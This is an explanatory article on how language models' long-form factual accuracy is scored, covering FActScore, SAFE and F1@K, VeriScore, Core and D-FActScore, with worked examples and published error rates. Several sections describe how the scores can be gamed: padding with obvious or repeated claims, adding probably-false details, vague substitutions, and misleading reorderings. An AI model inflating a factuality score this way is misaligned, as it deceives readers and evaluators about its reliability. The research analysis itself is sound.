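A program can look up each item in a reference list, but prose first has to be divided into claims. When researchers asked ChatGPT for biographies in 2023, its sentences averaged 4.4 claims each, and 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't. Marking such a sentence simply true or false would either miss the errors or discard the correct claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, proposed dividing the whole text into single claims, checking each against a source, and reporting the percentage that the source supports. Researchers working on summaries had divided texts into similar units since 2004, but FActScore (the usual spelling) made this a common way to score long answers from language models.

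### From a biography to a percentage

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of definite statements that an encyclopedia can confirm, and because their subjects range from the famous to the almost unknown. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across nationalities and levels of fame, and prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. They excluded answers in which the model declined. OpenAI's InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims ("atomic facts") in each remaining answer, and annotators corrected the list. A second group of annotators, hired as freelance fact-checkers, compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography.

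The score of one biography, y, is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here A is the list of claims in the biography, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the source, in this case Wikipedia. The sum adds 1 for each claim a that the source supports and 0 for each claim it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. The score measures factual precision but not recall, so it doesn't penalize a model for leaving facts out.

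The definition rests on three assumptions: that there is no dispute about whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

Marta Ellingsen, the imaginary botanist, can serve as an example. Suppose a model writes:

> Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in Tromsø on 3 May 1884 and studied in Bergen. She catalogued the mosses of the Lofoten islands and published the catalogue in 1921.

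Her encyclopedia entry agrees with all of this except that it gives her birthday as 12 August 1884 and the year of the catalogue as 1923.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marta Ellingsen was Norwegian. | Supported |
| Marta Ellingsen was a botanist. | Supported |
| She was born in Tromsø. | Supported |
| She was born on 3 May 1884. | Not supported |
| She studied in Bergen. | Supported |
| She catalogued the mosses of the Lofoten islands. | Supported |
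| She published the catalogue. | Supported |
| The catalogue appeared in 1921. | Not supported |

Six of the eight claims are correct, so the biography scores 75%. If each sentence were marked correct only when everything in it was right, only the first of the three would pass, and the score would be 33%.

### What the annotators found in 2023

The human study covered InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

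| Model | FActScore | Claims per answer | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | **42.5%** | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT | **58.3%** | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| PerplexityAI | **71.5%** | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% |

PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. It fell short partly because irrelevant claims count against a model just as unsupported ones do, and it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. ChatGPT's 58.3%, for example, is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the percentage of prompts it answered, with no adjustment for irrelevant claims. If those were excluded, ChatGPT would have scored about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85%.

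Other claims were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier error. One biography said that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows, but Wikipedia confirmed only one of them. The annotators rejected two claims for each of the other shows. They marked her appearance in the show as not supported, and the claim that it was a TV show as irrelevant. "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show", for example, is true, but it belonged in the biography only if she had been in it.

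Two annotators labelled each answer in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Most disagreements were over debatable questions, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, "was a producer". The first assumption seems to hold reasonably well for biographies, but would hold much less well for an essay on the causes of a war.

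### Rarer people and later sentences

Min and colleagues sorted the people into five levels of rarity, based on mentions in training text or views of the person's Wikipedia page, whichever number was higher. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could search. Earlier studies with short questions had found that search largely prevents this drop, so a long biography evidently requires more information than a search finds.

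For all three models, precision also fell from the beginning of a biography to the end. Min and colleagues suggested that this happens because biographies tend to begin with nationality and profession, which appear often in training text, and move on to details that rarely appear there. They suggested that early errors could also lead the model to make later ones.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested both explanations on GPT-4o. (They are a different team from the one that counted invented references in published papers.) They asked the model for biographies of the same 183 people at different lengths. About 94.5% of claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, roughly one in ten claims in the additional 400 words was wrong, compared with one in eighteen in the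 short version.

To test whether errors spread, they altered the first sentence of each biography, such as by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue from there. The later sentences were 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was unchanged. Longer preceding text did not lower accuracy either. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% correct whether it followed 100 or 400 words on their early life.

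The remaining possibility was that the model ran out of reliable information on a topic. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two, arranged so that both versions covered the same topics at the same total length. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. The gains are modest, but precision rose for every pair of topics, which fits this explanation. A user who asks for a longer biography is in effect asking for the details the model is least likely to get right.

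The test with altered openings probably understates how errors spread, though. In the altered first sentences, 83% of the claims were still correct, and a wrong birthday constrains the rest of a biography much less than a wrong profession does. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then made up an entire career to match. The model gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession separately, so it was uncertain about the claim on which it had based the rest.

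### Replacing the annotators with software

Human checking cost $4 per biography, which was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues automated it. InstructGPT splits the text into claims. For each claim, a search program finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page, and another model uses them to classify the claim as true or false. One version adds a second test, which hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that token is. In that version, a claim must pass both tests to be accepted.

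Without the passages, a checker built on ChatGPT scored ChatGPT's biographies at 90.1%, far above the annotators' 58.3%. Even with the passages, a checker can rely on its own assumptions and make the same wrong guess as the model it is checking. One accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh was Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although he is Canadian according to Wikipedia. Only the second test caught the error.

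Min and colleagues came within two percentage points of the human scores by choosing the best version for each of the three models. The choice mattered because the version with two tests put ChatGPT at 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure, but underestimated PerplexityAI by ten points.

A checker can also get the average score right while misjudging many individual claims. For ChatGPT's biographies, a simpler checker built on ChatGPT was better at identifying individual unsupported claims. It scored 80 against the other checker's 71 on F1, which rewards both finding errors and avoiding false alarms. But most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported claims, so its overall score was too high, at 65.1%. The other checker made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and cancelled out. That makes it more useful for comparing models, although the ChatGPT-based checker is more useful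 for finding an invented date in a particular biography.

Changing the software also changes the scores. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rescored the original biographies by ten models with freely available software, using one model to split the text and another to check the claims. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, down from 73.1% with one of the original checkers and 59.9% with the other. The ranking of the ten models was the same as with the first checker and differed from the second only in whether GPT-4 or ChatGPT came first. FActScores are therefore useful for comparing the accuracy of models scored with the same software, but a single score is much less informative on its own.

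### Where newer models stand

OpenAI used FActScore's questions to test GPT-5, with its reasoning model o3 as the checker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 lists the relevant claims in an answer, looks them up on the web in batches of ten, and marks each true, false or unsure. Without web search, the error rate was 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3 (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). With search, the rates were 1.0% and 5.7% (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*).

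ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023, so 41.7% of its claims failed. Not all of the drop from there to 3.7% is improvement, because the earlier checkers had only Wikipedia and failed any claim it didn't support. Most of the drop is probably real improvement, though, since the 2025 tests of GPT-4o used the same 183 names and about nine in ten claims were correct even in the longest biographies.

xAI has also used the test, which it describes as 500 biography questions. VentureBeat reported that Grok 4.1 had an error rate of 2.97%, down from 9.89% for earlier versions. Ranking Grok against GPT-5 on these figures would be unwise because scores depend so much on the software.

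At error rates this low, the test may be becoming less useful for the leading models. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) list only one hallucination test, which uses cases that users had flagged, and no biographies. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), a smaller successor, Martin Monperrus asked 29 models about his own life and checked the answers against what he knew. This avoids the gaps in Wikipedia but tests only one biography.

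### One invented quotation in forty claims

A biography with forty claims, one of them an invented quotation, scores 97.5%. It would score the same if the only error were instead the name of the subject's primary school.

Two very different models could also have the same average FActScore of 97.5%. One might make a single false claim in every forty-claim biography, while the other writes one entirely false biography for every 39 with no errors. The share of biographies with at least one error would distinguish them, since it is 100% for the first model and 2.5% for the second.

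OpenAI reports a figure of this kind, the share of ChatGPT answers with at least one major error, which is a crude way of weighting claims by importance. A model judges which errors are major, and even on the simpler question of whether a claim was correct, it agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the model was usually right and had found errors that people missed.

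A finer weighting could count the quotation ten times as much as any other claim. The biography would then score 39 out of 49, or about 80%. But someone has to choose the weight, and the right one depends on the reader.

Equal weights also favour vagueness, because "born in the nineteenth century" counts as much as an exact date. With the chances given earlier for Ellingsen's birth, 18% for the full date and 90% for the year, replacing the date with the year would raise the expected score of her eight-claim biography by nine points, with no deduction for the lost detail. In this case the less precise answer is also the better one. But the score would also reward a model for replacing dates it reliably gets right, which is a problem if the score is used to teach models when to be less precise.

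### False, or only missing from Wikipedia

The label "not supported" covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Thirteen each contradicted a single sentence on Wikipedia. One was that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on "November 25th, 2023", which was still months away when the annotators finished their work. Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020. Another was that the baseball player Eric Hacker was named Pitcher of the Year, when he was actually named Pitcher of the Week.

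Seven more claims failed because they were missing from a page that should have mentioned them, such as a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to various charities. An omission is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction, and this claim could well be true, since many actors give to charity. Another five were matters of opinion, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant and one came from an error in Wikipedia.

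This ambiguity matters most for little-known people, whose pages tend to be short. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about rare subjects against the whole web and found three were true. One was the title of Hibo Wardere's memoir, which her Wikipedia page left out. If a tenth of the unsupported claims about the rarest people were true, ChatGPT's score for them would rise from 16% to about 24%, and most of the fall from 80% would remain.

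A larger problem with the automated version is that it checks claims against only the subject's own Wikipedia page. A biography of Lanny Flaherty might mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. That claim fails because the fact is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. When Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims using the whole web, FActScore's verdicts matched the majority only 70% of the time. Their own method, which searches Google when Wikipedia doesn't support a claim, matched 89% of the time.

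LLMpedia, which audits text written by GPT-5-mini, checks claims against Wikipedia and selected websites and labels them supported, refuted or unverifiable. Its *Factuality Evaluation* lists 17,224 supported verdicts, 254 refuted and 15,390 unverifiable across the two sources combined. FActScore would count the refuted and unverifiable verdicts alike and give a precision of 52%. Excluding the unverifiable verdicts, 98.5% were supported. Neither number is the true error rate, since some of the unverifiable claims are surely invented, and no source will mention the typical invented detail about an obscure subject.

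Another later method, VeriScore, tries to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable ones. Human annotators preferred it to FActScore and the SAFE method in 93% of cases, according to *PhD Thesis Defense*, UMass Amherst's announcement of the doctoral examination of VeriScore's developer.

### Two men named Dick Hanley

FActScore can also give full marks to a biography of someone who never existed. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave Llama-2-13b-chat some Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote about one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. Every claim in the biography is true of one or the other, so it scores 100%, but a reader will think the swimmer died at about 34.

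Chiang and Lee's repair, D-FActScore, adds two steps before the checking. It first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. The formula is the same as before, except that a claim in group i needs the support of that group's page, Cᵢ, where previously any page would do:

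D-f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a]

The claims in Hanley's biography form a single group. If the swimmer's page fits that group best, the claim about 1970 fails. If the model had written "Another Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970", the claims would fall into two groups and all of them would pass.

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average, and gave models passages that might cover more than one of those people. Annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways.

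| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

D-FActScore reverses the order of the last two models, putting ChatGPT above Llama. Llama copied more faithfully from the passages, which FActScore rewards, but its biographies treated an average of 1.7 people as one. ChatGPT usually gave each person a separate biography. The gaps would be much smaller for ordinary names, since Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous ones. The models also date from 2023. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did but scored Llama eight points too high.

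In a merged biography, the model had support for each date but combined them wrongly, so the error isn't quite invention in the sense used so far. The problem for readers is the same, and in one respect worse, because anyone who looks up the date of death will seem to find it confirmed.

### Cutting the same text differently

The merged biography passes the check because splitting a text into claims removes the connections between them. Splitting can also make a single claim impossible to check. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is clear in a paragraph about *The Devil's Advocate*, but on its own it doesn't identify the film. Zhao and colleagues' method therefore rewrites a claim to stand alone before searching the web for it. OpenAI instead gives its checker the original question and the whole answer along with each batch of claims. Rewriting wouldn't have helped with Hanley, because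 "Dick Hanley died in 1970" already looks complete.

There is also no single correct way to divide a text into claims. In the 2023 study, annotators split 18% of the claims that InstructGPT had drafted and merged 34%. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a splitter returns "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan" as one claim, although it could easily be two. If the year is wrong and the city is right, the sentence scores zero when treated as one claim and one out of two when split.

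Ellingsen's biography shows how far this can move a score, with no change to the text or the encyclopedia.

| How the splitter treats the text | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Separates "born in 1884" from "born on 3 May" | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Merges the last two claims into "She published the catalogue in 1921" | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Writes only "She was born in 1884" and drops the day | 7 of 8 | 88% |

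The last row is the most worrying for invented details. The splitter has replaced a false date with a coarser one that is true, so the error never reaches the checker. Lage and Ostermann report that the splitter in the original software could write no more than 128 tokens of claims per sentence, so it could also lose details from long sentences. A sentence listing a dozen awards might well exceed that limit. Their comparison of splitters seems unlikely to catch such losses, because it matches each claim the software produced to the closest human one and doesn't check for claims the software left out.

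Splitting a text into claims can also remove the words that connect them. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's tallest peak. Both halves are true, so if the splitter returns them as two claims, the sentence gets a perfect score. D-FActScore doesn't catch this error, because it groups claims by person and doesn't check causal links between them. A biography would also pass if it correctly reported a scientist's illness and resignation but invented the connection between the two.

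## LongFact and SAFE: scores that also reward the number of correct claims

A model asked for a biography could score 100% on FActScore by writing only "Marta Ellingsen was a botanist", which would tell the reader almost nothing. Huang and Chen (2024) note in *FACTALIGN* that a model can get very high precision by making only the one statement it is most confident about. A useful score therefore has to fall when an answer leaves too much out, as well as when it gets things wrong.

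Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a score in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They also published a set of prompts, LongFact, and an automatic checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator).

### Checking claims with a search engine

GPT-4 wrote the LongFact prompts, which cover 38 topics. Some prompts are about particular objects and others are about general concepts. Wei and colleagues extended each prompt with a request for as many details and examples as possible, so the test measures how models do when a user asks for a long answer.

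Like FActScore, SAFE first uses a language model to split the answer into claims. The model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results, and can write further queries based on them. Finally, it decides whether the results support the claim.

Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with FActScore's human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They reviewed 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. If SAFE and the annotators were both right wherever they agreed, SAFE misjudged about 7% of all the claims. Wei and colleagues also found that SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than human checking.

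Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticize this comparison for using only biographies, although LongFact covers much more. SAFE was also slow and more expensive when they ran it with GPT-4. Checking 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes, and the fixed instructions for rewriting claims and judging their relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the text being checked.

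### A target for correct claims

The score that Wei and colleagues introduced is called F1@K, where K is the number of correct claims a reader is assumed to want. If an answer makes n claims and the source supports S of them, then

precision: P = S / n

recall: R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A short answer without errors therefore scores badly, as does a long answer full of errors. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

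Recall here is only a count of correct claims. It doesn't measure whether the answer includes the most important facts, so 64 correct claims about a botanist's house score as high as 64 about her work.

The choice of K can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer makes 30 claims, all correct, and another makes 90, of which 60 are correct. With K at 30, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one 0.80. With K at 100, the short answer scores 0.46 and the long one 0.63. Huang and Chen used 100. Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of question, at the median number of claims in the answers they were comparing, so adding a model that makes many claims can change every other model's score.

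It matters that recall counts only supported claims. The formula printed in *FACTALIGN* counts every claim, right or wrong. With K at 64, adding a false claim to an answer with 20 correct claims out of 25 would raise its score from 0.525 to 0.532 under that formula.

An answer with no supported claims scores 0, so "I don't know" scores the same as an entirely invented biography. (FActScore leaves such refusals out of its average.) *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a score of this type to compare several ways of making models more accurate. Methods that encourage a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong cut the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 65.6 to 30.2 across five sets of questions. The model could have made fewer errors and still scored lower if it lost more in recall than it gained in precision.

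### When a doubtful claim is worth adding

As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

Now add one claim that has a probability p of being correct. The expected score becomes 2(S + p) / (n + 1 + K). This is higher than the old score if

p > S / (n + K)

The right-hand side is half the current score, so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score.

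If the target is 64 correct claims, an answer with 50 claims, 40 of them correct, scores 80/114, or 0.70. A new claim then needs just over a 35% chance of being correct to raise the expected score. This means that adding a detail the model thinks has a 36% chance of being right improves the expected score, even though the detail is probably wrong. The score rises by 0.011 if the detail is right and falls by only 0.006 if it is wrong.

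The threshold is much higher for precision. The same answer has a precision of 80%, so a new claim raises the expected precision only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

F1@K becomes almost as strict once the answer has reached its target, because further correct claims no longer add to recall.

| Score | Answer so far | Chance a new claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40 of 50 correct | 80% |
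| F1@64 | 10 of 40 correct | 10% |
| F1@64 | 40 of 50 correct | 35% |
| F1@64 | 64 of 80 correct | 80% |

F1@K can't exceed 1, so the bar for adding a claim is at most 50% until the answer reaches the target number of correct claims. Up to that point, a model maximizing F1@K would include every claim it rated more likely true than false, and some it rated probably false. The bar is lowest for the lowest-scoring answers. If only 10 of an answer's 40 claims are correct, adding another with a 10% chance of being correct raises the expected score.

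With K set to the median number of claims, about half the answers don't exceed the target, so the lower bar applies to all of them. Even so, F1@K mainly favours educated guesses. A birth date picked from hundreds of equally likely dates has well under a 1% chance of being right, and adding it would almost always lower the expected score.

These calculations show which answers the score favours. A model will give such answers only if something leads it to, such as developers using the score as a reward in training.

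### A year in place of a date

F1@K favours more claims but not more precise ones. Suppose an answer about Ellingsen makes 49 claims, 40 of them correct, and the writer is deciding what to say about her birth. The table gives the expected scores for K = 64, counting the birth as one claim.

| What the answer says about her birth | Precision | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 0.708 |
| Full date, 18% likely to be right | 80.4% | 0.705 |
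| Full date, 50% likely to be right | 81.0% | 0.711 |
| Year only, 90% likely to be right | 81.8% | 0.718 |

Giving only the year is the best choice by both measures, because it adds as many claims as the full date and is more likely to be correct. The measures differ only on whether to include a full date that has a 50% chance of being correct or leave it out. On average, leaving it out gives higher precision, while including it gives a higher F1@64 because it adds a claim. F1@64 therefore rewards doubtful detail because it counts claims, but a model can also raise that count with safe, less specific claims.

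That result depends on how the software splits the text. If it splits "born on 3 May 1884" into two claims, one for the year and one for the day, including the day raises the expected F1@64 score once its chance of being right passes about 36%. The more finely the software splits text, the more a writer can gain by adding details to a sentence.

### Obvious claims, repeated

Precision scores reward a model that is careful enough to give only a year when it doesn't know the day, but they also reward one that repeats a trivial claim. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect precision.

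To find out how far a model could take this, the researchers wrote two kinds of bad biography by hand for five people. One kind consisted of obvious statements, and the other repeated a few easy facts and listed alternatives where the facts were uncertain. They used these examples to generate more, then trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write in each style. They scored the results with FActScore and with SAFE's version of precision.

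| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.68% | 70.3% | 0.35% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.35% | 36.0% | 4.37% |

GPT-2's obvious statements beat Mistral's ordinary biographies on both scores. GPT-2 did badly at repetition, probably because, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it.

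In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then padded the biographies with obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher on FActScore than the originals.

Jiang and colleagues measured only precision here. Repetition would help even more under F1@K, because every repeated claim also counts towards the target number of claims. Sixty-four copies of "Biden is a human" would have an F1@64 of 1 unless the software removed the duplicates.

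Core, their repair, is an extra step between splitting the text and checking the claims. The user, or a language model, first lists statements that are true of practically every subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". Core then gives each claim in the answer a weight

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where H is the list of obvious statements and P is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is, given that they are true. "He breathes" is nearly certain and gets a weight near zero, whereas "he piloted the Apollo 11 command module" gets a high one. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to the rule that no claim in the set may imply another. The checker sees only the selected claims.

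One of their examples concerns the astronaut Michael Collins. A splitter might return four claims: that he was the command module pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969, the command module pilot for Apollo 11, a command module pilot, and a pilot. Each claim implies the next, so the rule keeps only one, and the weights favour the most specific. The same rule would stop a model from collecting three points for saying that Ellingsen was born on 3 May 1884, in 1884 and in the nineteenth century. It would keep only the full date, the claim most likely to be wrong.

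Core, however, uses its weights only to choose which claims to check, and then counts each selected claim equally. "Born in 1884" therefore scores as much as a correct full date, unless it is so obvious that Core drops it.

In the table, padding no longer raises either score once Core is used. Core can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, Mistral's SAFE score for ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, which suggests that easy claims had raised the original score.

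### Claims that nobody can check

Some sentences should not count toward a factual score. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's splitter on texts of various kinds, it returned claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

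An uncheckable claim usually counts as unsupported, so a model can lose points for a joke or advice. An obvious claim, such as the one about 3.2, raises the score without adding useful information. SAFE's relevance check should remove both kinds of claim, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed checkable claims.

Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The splitter also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name as it extracts each claim. It found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. VeriScore then combines the verdicts using F1@K. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster checker, builds on VeriScore because VeriScore works on more kinds of text than FActScore or SAFE.

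VeriScore would keep "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, and it counts the claim as supported only if every part of it is. Adding a doubtful year to a sentence therefore can't raise the score, and it may cause an otherwise supported claim to be marked unsupported. Under a splitter that treats the year as a separate claim, adding it can raise the expected score even if the year has only a 36% chance of being correct. A model can still gain under VeriScore by putting a doubtful fact in a separate sentence.

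VeriScore doesn't distinguish false claims from claims that are merely missing from the source. Three annotators checked 320 claims against Google results and found 55% supported and 9 claims (2.8%) contradicted. Nearly all of the rest were inconclusive because the results didn't directly address some part of the claim. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most of the claims with that label are inconclusive.

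Vagueness caused some of those failures. One claim was that a systematic review on sex differences in the reinforcing effects of nicotine had appeared in a named journal in 2019. The annotators couldn't confirm this because the claim didn't identify the review. A less specific statement is less likely to be wrong, but it can be harder to check if it leaves out the detail that identifies its subject. Replacing a full birth date with just the year doesn't cause this problem, because the name still identifies the person.

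### True claims in a misleading order

None of these repairs would catch an answer that is misleading as a whole even though every claim in it is correct and informative. One example is the biography that merged two people named Dick Hanley, which FActScore gave a perfect score. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a large test of another kind of misleading answer, in which the events are real but their order is wrong.

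In their illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version keeps the same events but puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

The test, MontageLie, has 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini divided each summary into events, and a program shuffled them by a controlled amount. The model then wrote a new summary, adding one event at a time as if each followed the last. Every summary has four of these rewritten versions, from almost fully reversed to only slightly out of order. People checked a sample of 200 and judged that nearly all had changed the meaning while leaving the events intact.

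They measured how often a checker scores an accurate summary higher than a misleading one, so guessing would get 50%. FActScore got 50.45%, and AlignScore, which checks whole sentences, got 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini got 64.2% when it read the full source and summary before giving a score. FActScore had used the same model for its checking, so the loss of almost 14 points probably comes from splitting the text.

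Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events as well as each claim. It beat existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points. That would put it at roughly 65%, which is about the same as asking a model to read the whole text and still far from reliable.

The researchers made these summaries to deceive, so the test shows a gap in the scores, not how often models mislead in this way. F1@K has the same gap because it also relies on a separate verdict for each claim. Reordering a text would not change its precision or its number of supported claims.

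### What laboratories report

F1@K is common in research, but OpenAI's published results mostly use simpler error rates, either per claim or per answer. Its GPT-5 release came closer to measuring recall, because OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the number of correct claims per answer along with the two error rates. A smaller share of gpt-5-main's claims were incorrect than of those made by GPT-4o, the model it replaced (9.6% against 12.9%), but it also averaged fewer correct claims per answer (5.9 against 6.8).

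With those numbers, changing the target can reverse the ranking. If each model gave an answer with its average number of claims, F1@10 would be about 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for gpt-5-main, so GPT-4o would rank higher despite making more errors. With a target of 6, gpt-5-main would be slightly ahead.

Even when few claims are wrong, many answers can contain an error, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reported that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of answers had at least one major error. If every claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 5% of answers with 7 claims would contain an error, as would 55% of answers with 100 claims, such as long research reports. In practice, errors tend to occur together. For example, a model that misidentifies a person will get several claims wrong at once. This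 lowers the share of answers with an error, but long answers will still contain errors far more often than short ones.

Error rates from different releases are hard to compare. The GPT-5.2 card apparently listed GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers, but OpenAI had earlier published 4.5% and 4.8% for the same model. The questions or the grading must have changed, because the claim rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier value while the answer rate rose by about half.

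OpenAI has since tended to report relative changes on questions where users had flagged an error. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its whole answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The gap between these two improvements was wider in April, when the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer.

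The 23% presumably means 23% fewer errors, since a model that was already right more than 81% of the time couldn't become 23% more likely to be right. In that case, OpenAI's explanation works if the answers contained about a quarter more claims. An answer with 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, contains an error 64% of the time. If each claim is 23% less likely to be wrong but the answer has 25 claims, it still contains an error 63% of the time.

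GPT-5.5 is an improvement for readers who want as much correct information as possible, because it gives them more of it with a smaller share of errors. But anyone who prints an answer without checking it has almost the same chance of printing a mistake as before. A separate test in the same card looked for deceptive behaviour on ordinary ChatGPT questions and found more "fabricated facts" than with GPT-5.4, though OpenAI suspects false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations.

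OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes three sets of difficult questions: ordinary ones that call for many facts, ones where users had flagged errors, and medical, legal and financial ones. A model with web access graded the answers, and OpenAI measured errors per claim and per answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna matched that reduction on the medical, legal and financial questions but cut error rates by only about 30% on the other two sets.

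A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped the error rate per claim. Using questions where a user had reported an error in an answer, it instead measures how often a new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The first measure favours short answers, since a model can lower its rate by making fewer claims. The second depends much less on length because it counts only one known error per question.

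OpenAI corrects for length in its health tests, where doctors' criteria award points for what an answer includes and longer answers have more chances to earn them. On HealthBench, the main test, it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Before the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. GPT-5.1's answers were longer, averaging 4,222 characters to GPT-5's 2,904, so after the correction GPT-5 led 57.7 to 50.9. The deduction applies whether the extra text is true or false, so it discourages padding as well as invention.

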